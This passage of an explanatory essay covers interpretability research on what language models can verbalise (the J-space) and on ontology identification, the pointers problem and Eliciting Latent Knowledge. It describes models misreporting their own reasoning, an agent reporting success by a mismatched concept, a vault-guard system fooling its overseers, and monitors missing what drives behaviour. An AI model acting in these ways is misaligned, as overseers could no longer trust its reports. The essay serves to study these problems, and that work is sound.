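An unfamiliar concept would be especially easy to miss. The describing network learned from summaries in which Claude guessed, in ordinary English, what a model would be tracking, so it would probably describe an unfamiliar concept in the nearest familiar terms. The score might not reveal the mistake, because it is an average, like the lender's 97 per cent. Describing the credit model's state as "likely to miss payments" could work well for nearly every applicant and fail only for fishermen. Fraser-Taliente and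 colleagues also suspect that a model may hold some information in a form it can't put into words.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. For each token, their *Jacobian Lens* calculates how a small change in an internal state would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives a pattern of activity that generally leads to the token. The *J-space* is the set of states that combine a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

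When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked in 70 per cent of fifty such questions. This is good evidence that the model uses the pattern roughly as a person would use the concept of a spider, at least for working out how many legs an animal has.

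Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a typical representation. Yet when the model had to name something it had thought of, replacing only this part put the new concept among its five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest was replaced.

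What a model reports can therefore differ from what guides the rest of its behaviour. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right length while no number appeared in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and that number appeared in the J-space.

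The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity as a whole. Much of the rest seems to handle grammar and other routine work, so it isn't necessarily full of alien concepts. But the method could hardly identify an alien concept, because it can only label activity with tokens from the model's vocabulary. It represents "prompt injection", for example, as two separate tokens, and it can show that "spider" and "eight" are both active but not how they are related. Some of its results make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name or something they have failed to recognise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* likewise treats the J-space as an approximation of the space in which the model works.

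### Checking what a word means

The most useful cases for checking what a word means are those where its likely meanings give different answers. For "high risk", these would include a fisherman who has always repaid his loans and an office worker with a steady salary who has defaulted three times. A hundred files of seasonal workers would contain about sixty such cases, compared with about three in a hundred files chosen at random. It is hard to think of the right group, so it helps to sort these cases by every feature in the files and look for clusters.

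Someone can also check what conclusions the system draws from the word. If "high risk" means that missed payments are likely, then a model that also predicts the lender's losses should predict more losses for applicants it marks high risk. Asking for a definition isn't enough, because a language model can repeat the lender's definition from its training text and still apply the word by another rule. Similarly, Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.

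Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can strengthen or replace the pattern that seems to stand for "high risk" and see what else changes. If the pattern represents the lender's concept, strengthening it should raise both the predicted losses and the recommended interest rate. If the model instead starts describing applicants as freelancers or farmers, the label is probably wrong. Testing several tasks is important because, as the Spanish passage shows, a pattern that controls the model's reports may have no effect on its other behaviour.

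The lender can also ignore the label "high risk" and look at who misses payments. But a lender who refuses every high-risk applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid, so it would have to lend to a random sample of them. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 240 fishermen about whom the model and staff disagreed, and only two miss a payment. The label then predicted missed payments poorly for this group, whatever the label means. Mathematics has an unusually good check of this kind, since Lean can test a proof without relying on the system's explanation of it.

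### Instructions in our words, goals in the machine's

A mismatch can do more harm when the word is part of an instruction. Suppose the lender tells an AI agent to make fewer high-risk loans. An agent that uses the uneven-income concept will turn fishermen away and report that it has succeeded, which is true by its own concept of "high-risk".

AI safety researchers call the general difficulty *ontology identification*. An *ontology* here is the set of things that a model of the world contains, and the problem is to find what in a machine's ontology, if anything, corresponds to the things people mention in a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers might define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the machine later adopts a theory that describes the world only in terms of fields, its new model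 won't contain the atoms that the definition refers to.

Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in a 2011 paper. He proposed matching states in the old and new models by how each state leads to others, then carrying the values across. Suppose a robot's old map divides a corridor into four squares, and its goal gives the second square a value of 10 and the others 0. A better map divides the corridor into five squares. The end squares match, because the robot can't move past them on either map. The new middle square corresponds equally well to the old second and third squares, so a natural choice is to give it their average value, 5. This gives the robot a usable goal, but not necessarily the one its owner wanted. If the owner valued the second square because it contained a charging point, the right values for the new map depend on where the charger is.

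Wentworth's *pointers problem* (2020) arises even if the machine's model never changes. People mostly care about things they infer and can't observe directly. Parents want their daughter to be happy, not just to smile whenever they look. Happiness is part of the parents' model of the world, but a machine might predict everything they will ever see without anything in its own model that corresponds to happiness. The parents would have no way to point the machine at what they want. Wentworth's later theorem about natural latents gives some hope, because it describes when another mind's model must at least contain the relevant information. But the machine would still have to use that information when it pursues the goal.

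It is also hard to train a machine to report what it knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. The people train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" and mark its answers by what they can see. The system can score well either by reporting whether the diamond is there or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answer until a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, and then the people would mark the wrong answer as correct. The lender, by contrast, could discover its mistake about fishermen by waiting to see who repaid.

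Language models have an advantage over the machines in these examples, because they learn words such as "diamond" and "happy" from people and can usually explain them well. But the experiment with the Spanish passage is a reason for caution, because a model can represent a human concept and use it to answer questions while other activity controls the rest of its behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues add that safety monitoring depends on categories that people can specify, such as deception and manipulation, and that these may cover only part of what influences a model's behaviour.

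The lender can reduce the risk by describing the result it wants and leaving out the label. It could tell the agent to keep missed payments below one in twenty and to refer any unusual group of applicants to the staff. This works because bank records show who has paid. This is much harder for a goal such as making someone happy, because no such record exists.
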